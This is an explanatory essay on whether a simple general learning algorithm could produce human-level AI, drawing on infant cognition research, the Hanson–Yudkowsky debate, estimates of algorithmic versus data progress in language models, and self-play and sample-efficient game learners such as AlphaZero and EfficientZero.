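The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and space. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed babies a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen, which either stopped where the hidden box should have blocked it or swung through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer when the screen swung through, even though they had already grown bored with that movement. They seemed to expect the box to go on existing and to be solid.

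However, a five-month-old has had time to learn this. Byrnes points out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds of experience. Newborns are a better test. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, Izard, Sann, Spelke and colleagues (2009) played sequences of four or twelve sounds to babies at most a few days old. The babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects.

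Byrnes has several replies to findings about newborns. One is that the finding may be wrong. For example, textbooks often report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but flashing lights and bursts of music make them stick out their tongues too. If the finding is right, the baby may have learned the behaviour in the womb, or the brainstem may produce it. Each of these replies is possible, but together they make his view hard to test, because at least one can be given for almost any ability reported at birth.

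Zador thinks that AI researchers overestimate how much animals in general learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. Zador also argues that evolution favors innate ability. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth and the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner. We should therefore expect animals to learn mainly what they can't inherit, such as where the local fruit trees are.

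This is strong evidence about colts and spiders, but weaker evidence about people, who Zador agrees spend unusually long learning. Byrnes can also accept nearly all of these examples, because he attributes innate behaviour to the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls drives such as hunger. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Byrnes thinks that the parts that don't learn from scratch make up less than 10% of the brain. He and Zador do disagree about whether the cortex itself starts with useful content. Zador cites an area of the cortex that specialises in faces, although he says that each individual has to learn particular faces.

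The cortex could also start somewhere between a random network and finished skills, because the genome can arrange for practice before birth. Before a young mouse opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retinas. In *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that these waves resemble what the mouse will later see as it moves forward, and that they help its visual system to detect motion.

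Genes also control when the cortex learns. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that when they kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first two or three months, very few cells in its visual cortex later responded to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had no such effect. These results show that the cortex needs suitable data during an early critical period. An engineer copying the brain might have to copy this timetable, or might be able to drop it, since a machine doesn't have to lose its ability to learn with age.

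### Skills too new for evolution

Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming avoids much of this dispute, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He grants that the argument does not extend to sight. He told Patel that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, presumably with help from this kind of vision.

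People's success at mathematics and programming is good evidence that human learning extends far beyond the skills that evolution selected for. It is weaker evidence that the inherited part of the learner is simple, because mathematics may rely on older abilities, such as a sense of quantity and the ability to follow grammar. Mathematics also suits human brains partly because people designed it for each other and gradually replaced the parts that didn't fit. Europeans, for example, used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years before they adopted the digits that children learn today, which make multiplication easier.

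Zador takes the opposite view in a set of slides: "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." He thinks animals only seem to learn faster because they start with so much structure. Nobody has settled this directly, since researchers can't remove what people have inherited and measure how fast they learn without it.

### How much comes from culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their achievements much more to accumulated culture than to individual brainpower. In one of his examples, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the most knowledgeable Inuit in north-western Greenland, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows. Although they had ordinary human brains and good reason to reinvent the kayak, they went without these tools for about forty years, until another group of Inuit arrived and showed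 them how to make them.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people at "small to none". On this view, evolution mainly gave people an urge to imitate, and almost everything clever that they do, including counting, is something they have copied. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) provide some support in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but the children did far better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. (The children still had a lot of growing up to do, of course.)

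Researchers have brought up chimpanzees among people, and the results suggest that the strong version of this view is wrong. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) describes how Herbert Terrace's team taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim for nearly four years. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his longer sequences were mostly repetition and showed no convincing grammar. He often copied his teachers, so a lack of imitation doesn't explain the failure. A child with the same teaching would have done far better, so the difference must lie in the learner.

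Culture matters more for how long progress takes. With Byrnes's single brain design, it took billions of people a few hundred thousand years to get from the first modern humans to rockets. One general learner without any culture would probably invent very little in its lifetime, however good its algorithm. But an AI could read what people have already written, so to reach human level it would only have to learn farming and physics, as each generation of students does, rather than invent them. Henrich's view is therefore a bigger problem for the idea that such a learner would quickly go far beyond people than for the idea that it would quickly reach human level.

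### How simple is the whole?

Byrnes generally answers the evidence for innateness by saying that evolution supplied the learning rule and the reward signals rather than the knowledge. He stresses in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that a system can learn from scratch without being a blank slate, because it can inherit learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan, and learning rates that vary between areas and change with age. The system doesn't have to be simple either, since he says that 50,000 quite different algorithms in different parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doesn't think the cortex is like that. So evidence that the cortex starts untrained is not, by itself, evidence that a few principles describe it.

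A full description of the learner must also include its rewards. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one. The bird can learn to sing by trial and error, but only because evolution built in that recognition. People presumably need many such built-in reward signals, for things like pain, hunger and company. The older parts of the brain do look complicated. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti, Hodge and colleagues (2023) sampled more than three million cell nuclei and found especially diverse neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem.

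Sutskever is more optimistic about this part. He suggested to Patel that emotions act as a built-in value function and may be simple enough for people to map. He described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. If Sutskever is right about the cause, competence depends on inherited emotions as well as on the learning algorithm.

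An engineer wouldn't need to copy the whole brain. A machine can do without a sense of smell, and a few people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum. Biology can also use a complicated mechanism to do something simple. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm, which a programmer could replace with one line of code for a sine wave. But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, and that the brain looks much more complex.

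The brain makes it fairly likely that one learning method can cover the range of human skills, and that the method's description is short compared with what it learns. A few principles might describe the method, but probably not the drives, timetable and wiring plan that make it work in a person. Nobody knows how many of those a machine could do without.

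## How many new ideas did today's systems need?

Ideas in machine learning are easier to count than mechanisms in the brain, because engineers wrote most of those ideas down. Language models are the most general systems anyone has built, so their history is evidence about whether building a simple general learner would take only a few more insights.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from content, meaning the knowledge, habits and specialised tools that accumulate over a long time. He expected AI, like most technologies, to become useful only after a large community had made thousands of small improvements. He allowed for a few big insights but thought they were rare. Yudkowsky thought a mind's architecture, its basic design, matters much more. He guessed about ten insights,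 and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the programs of the time from a system that could far exceed people.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project to build an AI by typing common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson found it promising, but Yudkowsky thought it was nearly worthless. He suggested replacing all the English words in such a database with meaningless labels to see what the program could still do.

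In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. It used one neural network and no human games, and it was stronger than earlier versions, which had used two networks and started from expert human games. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that if machines are held back by a lack of accumulated knowledge, centuries of Go teaching should have helped, but DeepMind discarded it and the program improved. He also pointed out that in about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human.

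Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple general tool, like linear regression or a method for sorting lists, which are also superhuman at what they do. He argued that useful software mostly combines many such tools, and that managing the combination is the hard part. In his view, a system that could do most of the jobs in an economy would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than to a single product's. He asked for a dataset of software innovations that showed AI advancing in unusually large jumps.

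Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much one can conclude from a single success in a narrow domain. Hanson had the stronger argument on that point, because Go has exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear result at the end of every game. Yudkowsky expected this reply. He said the remaining defence of Hanson's view was that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn, and he asked people to write that assumption down and watch whether it failed. Hanson's position is also hard to test, because he can describe almost any single breakthrough as one more tool.

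People who have reviewed the debate disagree about who predicted better. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson was closer on computation, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between groups, and both happened.

Language models don't fully match what either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. One fairly simple architecture handles contracts, computer code and poetry, although Hanson had expected such breadth to require a complicated collection of tools. But the models got this breadth by training on a large part of everything people have written, and Yudkowsky had expected a good architecture to need much less. Hanson was right that content matters, but the content that worked was ordinary writing that nobody had prepared for a machine.

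### Six landmark discoveries

Some people think human-level AI must be far off because language models can't get there and a "new paradigm" has to come first. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the second step doesn't follow. He lists the landmark discoveries behind current models:

- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers (1967)
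- modern deep learning (2010)
- the Transformer, the architecture behind language models, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one (2017)
- chatbots that developers trained on people's ratings of their answers (2022)
- models that reason at length before answering (2024)

He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so he expects to wait about nine more for something as important. For something as important as deep learning he expects sixteen. His figures fit a standard version of the rule. If $a$ years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

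$$\frac{a}{a+t}.$$

With $a = 9$, there is a 50% chance of an advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. With $a = 16$, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

He considers two objections. The first is that later discoveries might be harder because researchers find the easy ones first. He answers that the number of researchers has also grown, which usually keeps the rate of discovery about constant. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to exploit, as the Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He thinks most of that delay came from building up computing power, which companies now have.

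The calculation is weaker than these replies. Lindy's Law assumes that today is a typical moment in the gap between two advances. In 1968, a year after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given an even chance of another landmark within a year, and about a 2% chance that none would come until 2010. The answer also depends on which advances count as equally important. If reasoning models are as big a step as the Transformer, the current gap began in 2024, and the formula gives an even chance of another such step within two years. The next paradigm also might not be the one that human-level AI needs.

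The length of Alexander's list also depends on what counts as one insight, and another historian could easily list three or thirty. The Transformer is a single entry, but it combines several ideas, some of which are older than 2017. The list has no separate entry for backpropagation, the method for working out how much each parameter in a network contributed to an error, although none of the last four entries would have been practical without it.

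A list made afterwards also includes only the ideas that worked. In 2016 nobody knew which of many proposed architectures would matter. Six may be a fair count of the big ideas in the final design, but researchers had to try far more, and the number they had to try had a greater effect on how long the work took.

One way around the counting problem is to weigh ideas by how much computation they save. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that companies often find improvements that reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally about 10. If their effects multiply, about thirteen 1.2x improvements save as much as one 10x improvement. Whether progress comes mainly from big ideas therefore depends on how common each size of improvement is, which would have to be measured.

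### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation models need each year to reach a chosen score. If one model needed 100 units in 2022 and another needed 25 in 2023, the yearly improvement is 4x. "Quickly" here means with little computation, not with few examples.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which had all tried to predict the same Wikipedia or newspaper text. They began with a known formula for the average penalty per token:

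$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the penalty that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little text. The researchers then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and looked for the rate that best fitted the data. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Growth in computation still contributed more to overall progress than better algorithms did. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had found a similar rate for image recognition.

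Predicting text is a narrow skill, and models soon score near 100% on most tests of broader skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and its score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. The main estimate is 6x a year, but two other analyses of the data give about 10x and 20x.

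The highest estimates are for catching up, or reaching a level that another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates this kind of progress at 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the older figures, this estimate includes improvements made after pretraining. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs, so these figures are weaker evidence of how fast the leaders advance.

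Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own guess, which he holds loosely, is 10x a year for all stages of training.

| Source | What it covers | Saving per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x across model families |
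| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the computation. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement each month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time, which is false and could bias the estimate in either direction.

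Ho's guess also looks odd when applied to actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so savings of 10x a year would compound to nearly a millionfold. Yet their architectures are fairly similar. The savings must come from something other than architecture, or from a few changes that matter more than they seem to.

### Ideas that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace these savings to particular inventions. The estimate from 2024 implied a total saving of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without various improvements, and found that the improvements together saved only 7.9x. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x, so their effects partly overlapped. Even after the researchers added estimates from other studies for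 improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100x.

They think most of the difference comes from ideas that save more computation as models grow. Before the Transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a limited memory. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computation used in 2023 gives 352x.

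The other such change corrected a rule developers had followed, which put most extra computation into larger models and too little into more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, and that everything else they counted reduced it by a factor of 2.6.

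Together these make about 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings, of which the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 10.4. This is the best quantitative support for the idea that a few insights produced most of the progress. It also means that much of the measured progress came from building larger models rather than from new ideas. Suppose a new architecture cuts the compute needed by 10x for small models and 100x for large ones. If developers adopt it and then spend seven years building larger models without changing anything else, a comparison with the old architecture shows another tenfold improvement. One imagined series of growing models improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

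The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the study extrapolates its trends across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The study also leaves a gap of 6.5x and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho still thinks that dependence on scale explains an important part of the measured progress.

If the result is right, insights are harder to find as well as more valuable. A researcher with a small computer would have seen a useful improvement from the Transformer, but one far smaller than 352x. Ho adds that researchers at the leading companies also report the opposite problem, where many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones.

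### How much of it was data?

Better data also reduces the computation a model needs, so some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data instead. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it does. He compares Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, with Qwen3, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in 2025. Their architectures and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 scores far higher on tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same computation, to see which change helps more.

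Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At the largest size they tested, newer data saved 12x and newer recipes saved 3.7x. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 dataset started with a much larger part of the web and chose pages using a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

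The newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying their separate savings would give 44x, but the two overlap. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit especially from carefully chosen data because they have little capacity to waste, and that the test was mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Many recipe improvements matter because they stop very large training runs from failing, which small runs can't show.

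This conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' findings less than it might seem to, because their study covers the switch to the Transformer, while Patel and Han begin after it. Gundlach's team also measured how well a model predicts text, and better-chosen training data improves that much less than it improves scores on tests of reasoning or knowledge. Data may therefore have contributed most of the recent improvement on such tests, even if the Transformer contributed most of the improvement in prediction.

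Byrnes combines the two explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have saved only about 10x since the Transformer, or roughly 30% a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he raised this figure from 3–5x after readers pointed out newer techniques he had missed. One reader estimated that one of these techniques, an improved method for adjusting parameters called Muon, saved 2x by itself.

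Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 1/600 as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by 6x, better learning algorithms by 5x, code that uses the hardware better by 2.5x, and better data by 8x. These factors multiply to 600x, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible.

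He also thinks that some higher estimates count the same progress twice. Amodei has guessed that the improvement is now about 4x a year, which would come to 16,000x over seven years. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them reduces the share of their power that it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, but an outsider has already counted it as part of the extra hardware. (Amodei was describing the current rate and may not think it was always so high.)

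Data and ideas can't always be separated. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that earn a good grade are data, but they were useless for training until someone worked out the method. One of Byrnes's readers made this objection, and it applies to any attempt to divide the credit for reasoning models between data and algorithms.

### Why open models catch up

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites an estimate from Epoch AI that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks this is because data drives progress. A competitor can send questions to a closed model through its public interface and train on the answers, a technique called distillation, but it can't copy the model's settings and training tricks that way. He argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks were the main source of progress.

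Distillation works. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model called BERT for about 3% of the computation, not counting what it took to train BERT. But this doesn't show where the original model's ability came from. A closed model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its architecture and its reinforcement learning. If a company used a secret algorithm to train an excellent model, competitors could still copy many of the results by training on its answers. Patel's view and the opposite view therefore both predict that copying is easy.

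Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and when developers publish their work. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have published many details of their architectures and training methods. Just learning that something can be done helps other developers too. Part of the gap would close even without copying, because if the computation needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, a developer four months behind needs less than half as much. The gap may be wider than it looks, though, if open models are better at tests than at ordinary work.

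A better test would compare developers who had access to a leading model's answers with similar developers who didn't. If the second group fell years behind, Patel's explanation would look much stronger. For now, how quickly developers catch up is better evidence for Hanson's prediction that improvements would spread than for any particular division between ideas and data.

### Few insights and much data

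There is evidence both that today's systems needed few new insights and that they needed a lot of data. The largest gains in efficiency from better algorithms seem to come from very few changes, above all the Transformer, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But those changes helped so much only because companies supplied enormous amounts of computation and human writing, and much of the improvement since then has come from choosing and making better data. Both of these points are closer to Hanson's view.

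The implications for a learner that doesn't exist yet are less clear. Byrnes thinks that once people have the right basic idea, they get close to the best achievable efficiency quite soon. He sees the modest improvement since the Transformer as evidence for this, though not strong evidence. If he is right, finding the idea would be the slow part, and the history of the Transformer doesn't show how long that takes.

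Millidge draws a similar conclusion from the training data. Companies now pay experts to write examples for one skill after another, and he thinks a system that needs this must lack some central part of learning, which would leave room for an important missing insight. But broad competence may also require a great deal of content however good the algorithm is. We can't tell which is right from language models, because nobody has yet built a comparably general learner that needed much less.

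## How fast do machines learn when practice is cheap?

A program can learn a board game starting with only the rules and producing all its own data, whereas a language model needs human writing. Games therefore show how far a fairly simple learning algorithm can get when practice data is very easy to produce.

### How self-play works

In self-play, a system generates its experience by playing against itself. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero and then for AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learns. A neural network receives a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its parameters start out random,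 so at first these outputs are worthless. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position. This is a tree search. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to positions with high estimates, and that it has not yet tried often.
2. The program counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into new probabilities, which are usually better than the network's own. It uses them to pick its move.
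3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those from the search and its estimates move towards the actual result.
5. The next games use the adjusted network, so the search starts from better guesses and improves on them again.

For each position, the training algorithm tries to reduce the penalty

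$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

where $z$ is the result, $v$ is the network's estimate of it, $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for the same move. (There is also a small penalty for large parameters.) Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search chose it 600 times out of 800. The target is then 75%, and training raises the network's figure towards it. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is $0.8^2$, or 0.64.

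The search improves on the network because it looks ahead. If an attractive move loses the queen three moves later, the search will find the loss and favor other moves. The search also addresses Turing's complaint that rewards carry little information. The result of a chess game carries less than two bits, but the search provides a detailed target for every move. It computes these targets from the exact rules, which takes a lot of computation but no teacher.

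### Fast by the clock, slow by experience

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in three days, and DeepMind eventually trained it for 40 days. It played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaZero's training used far more hardware: 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the network. Silver and colleagues gave these figures in 2017:

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Passed an earlier champion program |
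| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It reports a longer Go training run of 13 days. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps.

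A human professional plays about five games a day, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). That makes 1,825 games a year, or about 55,000 over a thirty-year career. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, the equivalent of 800 such careers. It passed Stockfish after roughly 19 million games, or about 340 careers.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between AlphaZero and grandmasters. Stockfish was already much stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have reached grandmaster strength before it matched Stockfish, and with fewer games. Grandmasters also learn from books, coaches and other people's games. But even if a grandmaster studied ten games for every one he played, AlphaZero's total would still be about 70 times as large.

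AlphaZero was quick by the clock mainly because so many chips played at once. Each of the 5,000 played about 8,800 games in nine hours, or one every four seconds. A single chip at that speed would have needed five years to play all 44 million. AlphaZero also examined far more positions than a person does. Demis Hassabis told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat, while AlphaZero searched about 60,000 a second. (Stockfish searched about 60 million.)

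AlphaZero resembles the thousand ordinary copies in the earlier example of pooled practice rather than the sample-efficient one. It still learns quickly. If a laboratory can practise a skill 5,000 times in parallel at little cost, it may not care that the learner uses practice inefficiently.

### What carried over from chess to Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with the same type of network, the same search and the same settings except for the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. AlphaGo Zero had benefited from turning each Go position into eight training examples, since a position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess and shogi don't have these symmetries, and AlphaZero didn't use them in Go either.

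AlphaZero's network design suits games like Go, where a local pattern means the same thing anywhere on the board. It was a less obvious fit for chess, where a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Earlier programs that could play many games had been fairly weak, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be "general *and* strong".

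DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. A chess player who takes up shogi already understands forks and the need to protect the king, but AlphaZero had to learn them again. The chess network could not have taken a Go position as input, because engineers had written a different format for each game's positions and moves. DeepMind chose to train the networks separately, so its results don't show whether knowledge of chess could help with shogi.

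AlphaZero supports the claim that one simple algorithm can learn different skills, but only within a narrow range. Chess, shogi and Go are all board games in which two players take turns and can see everything. The engineers also supplied the complete rules, which the search needed to look ahead. Outside games, learning the rules is often a large part of the task.

### Two hours of play

Other researchers have tried to make learners that need much less practice. They usually test them on Atari 100k, a set of 26 old video games. The learner gets the screen images and the score, but not the rules. It may take 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. DQN, an earlier Atari program, trained on about 925 hours.

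Researchers compare the learner's score with that of a professional human player who also had about two hours to get used to the game:

$$\frac{\text{learner's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0% means the learner did as well as pressing buttons at random, and 100% means it matched the person. In Pong, for example, random play scores −20.7 and the person scores 14.6, so a learner that scores 20.1 gets about 116%.

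Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero averaged 194% of human performance over the 26 games, with a median of 109%, and beat the person in 14 of them. DQN had a slightly higher average and a slightly lower median, but it used 500 times as much play.

EfficientZero extends MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches ahead as AlphaZero does, but without the rules. MuZero instead learns a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and searches within those predictions. With only two hours of play, MuZero had a median score of just 23%. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

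- EfficientZero checks each prediction of the next situation against what actually appears on the screen. This comparison involves hundreds of numbers, so each moment of play teaches it more than a single score could.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps rather than the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to name the frame in which it happens.
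- It reuses old play more carefully. Early games record the decisions of a poor player, so EfficientZero keeps only a short stretch of what happened and works out the rest by searching with its current network.

When the researchers removed the check against the screen, the average fell from 194% to 88%. Removing either of the other changes brought it down to a little under 150%.

All of this reduces the practice needed by using more computation on each moment of practice. But the extra computation doesn't have to take long. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a more recent system trained for about 3.5 hours per game on a machine with consumer graphics cards.

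### How large a step was it?

In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about whether EfficientZero was the kind of sudden jump that a single insight can produce. Christiano expects progress on important problems to be fairly smooth because many people work on them, and Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero might refute this. The blogger Gwern had guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano found that believable, perhaps even low, but guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about 4x and 2x. He also pointed out that SPR, an academic group's method, already made richer predictions than MuZero, so much of EfficientZero's gain could come from combining SPR with MuZero's search.

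An earlier paper, *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), supports the idea that the field had missed easy gains. It found that in some games, such as Pong, an existing algorithm could match its usual results with 5–10% of the usual data. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the work leading to human-level AI might be just as neglected beforehand. Christiano thought this very unlikely, because anything close to transforming the economy would attract far more money and people than Atari research had.

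Progress continued after EfficientZero, but more slowly. These are some of the results that *EfficientZero V2* (2024) compares:

| System | Year | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero V2 also learned 20 movement tasks with simulated bodies, such as balancing a pole or walking on two legs. It did much better than a leading rival when learning from camera images alone, although its advantage shrank when both had more practice. This is further evidence that one learning algorithm can work in quite different settings.

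### Where single games still fail

The averages on Atari 100k are flattering. EfficientZero V2 scored about fourteen times the human level in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Breakout and two other games account for more than half of its total. It beat the person in 15 of the 26 games, only one more than the original EfficientZero, and some of its failures were severe:

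| Game | Random play | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private Eye | 25 | 100 | 69,571 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,974 | 42,055 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 29.6 |

In Freeway, a player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. Random play scores nothing, so a beginner may never get a reward to learn from. A person knows what a road is and tries to cross it. Machines can learn to cross too, since the original EfficientZero scored 21.8, but a method that is better on average can still be worse at a particular game.

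Researchers were still working on the test in 2026. *From Observations to Events* (2026) adds a way of detecting important events to existing world models, and *JEDI* (2026) builds a world model with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. But the system in *NASDAQ* (2026) still scored far below the person in Alien (1,183 against 7,128) and Battle Zone (4,880 against 37,188).

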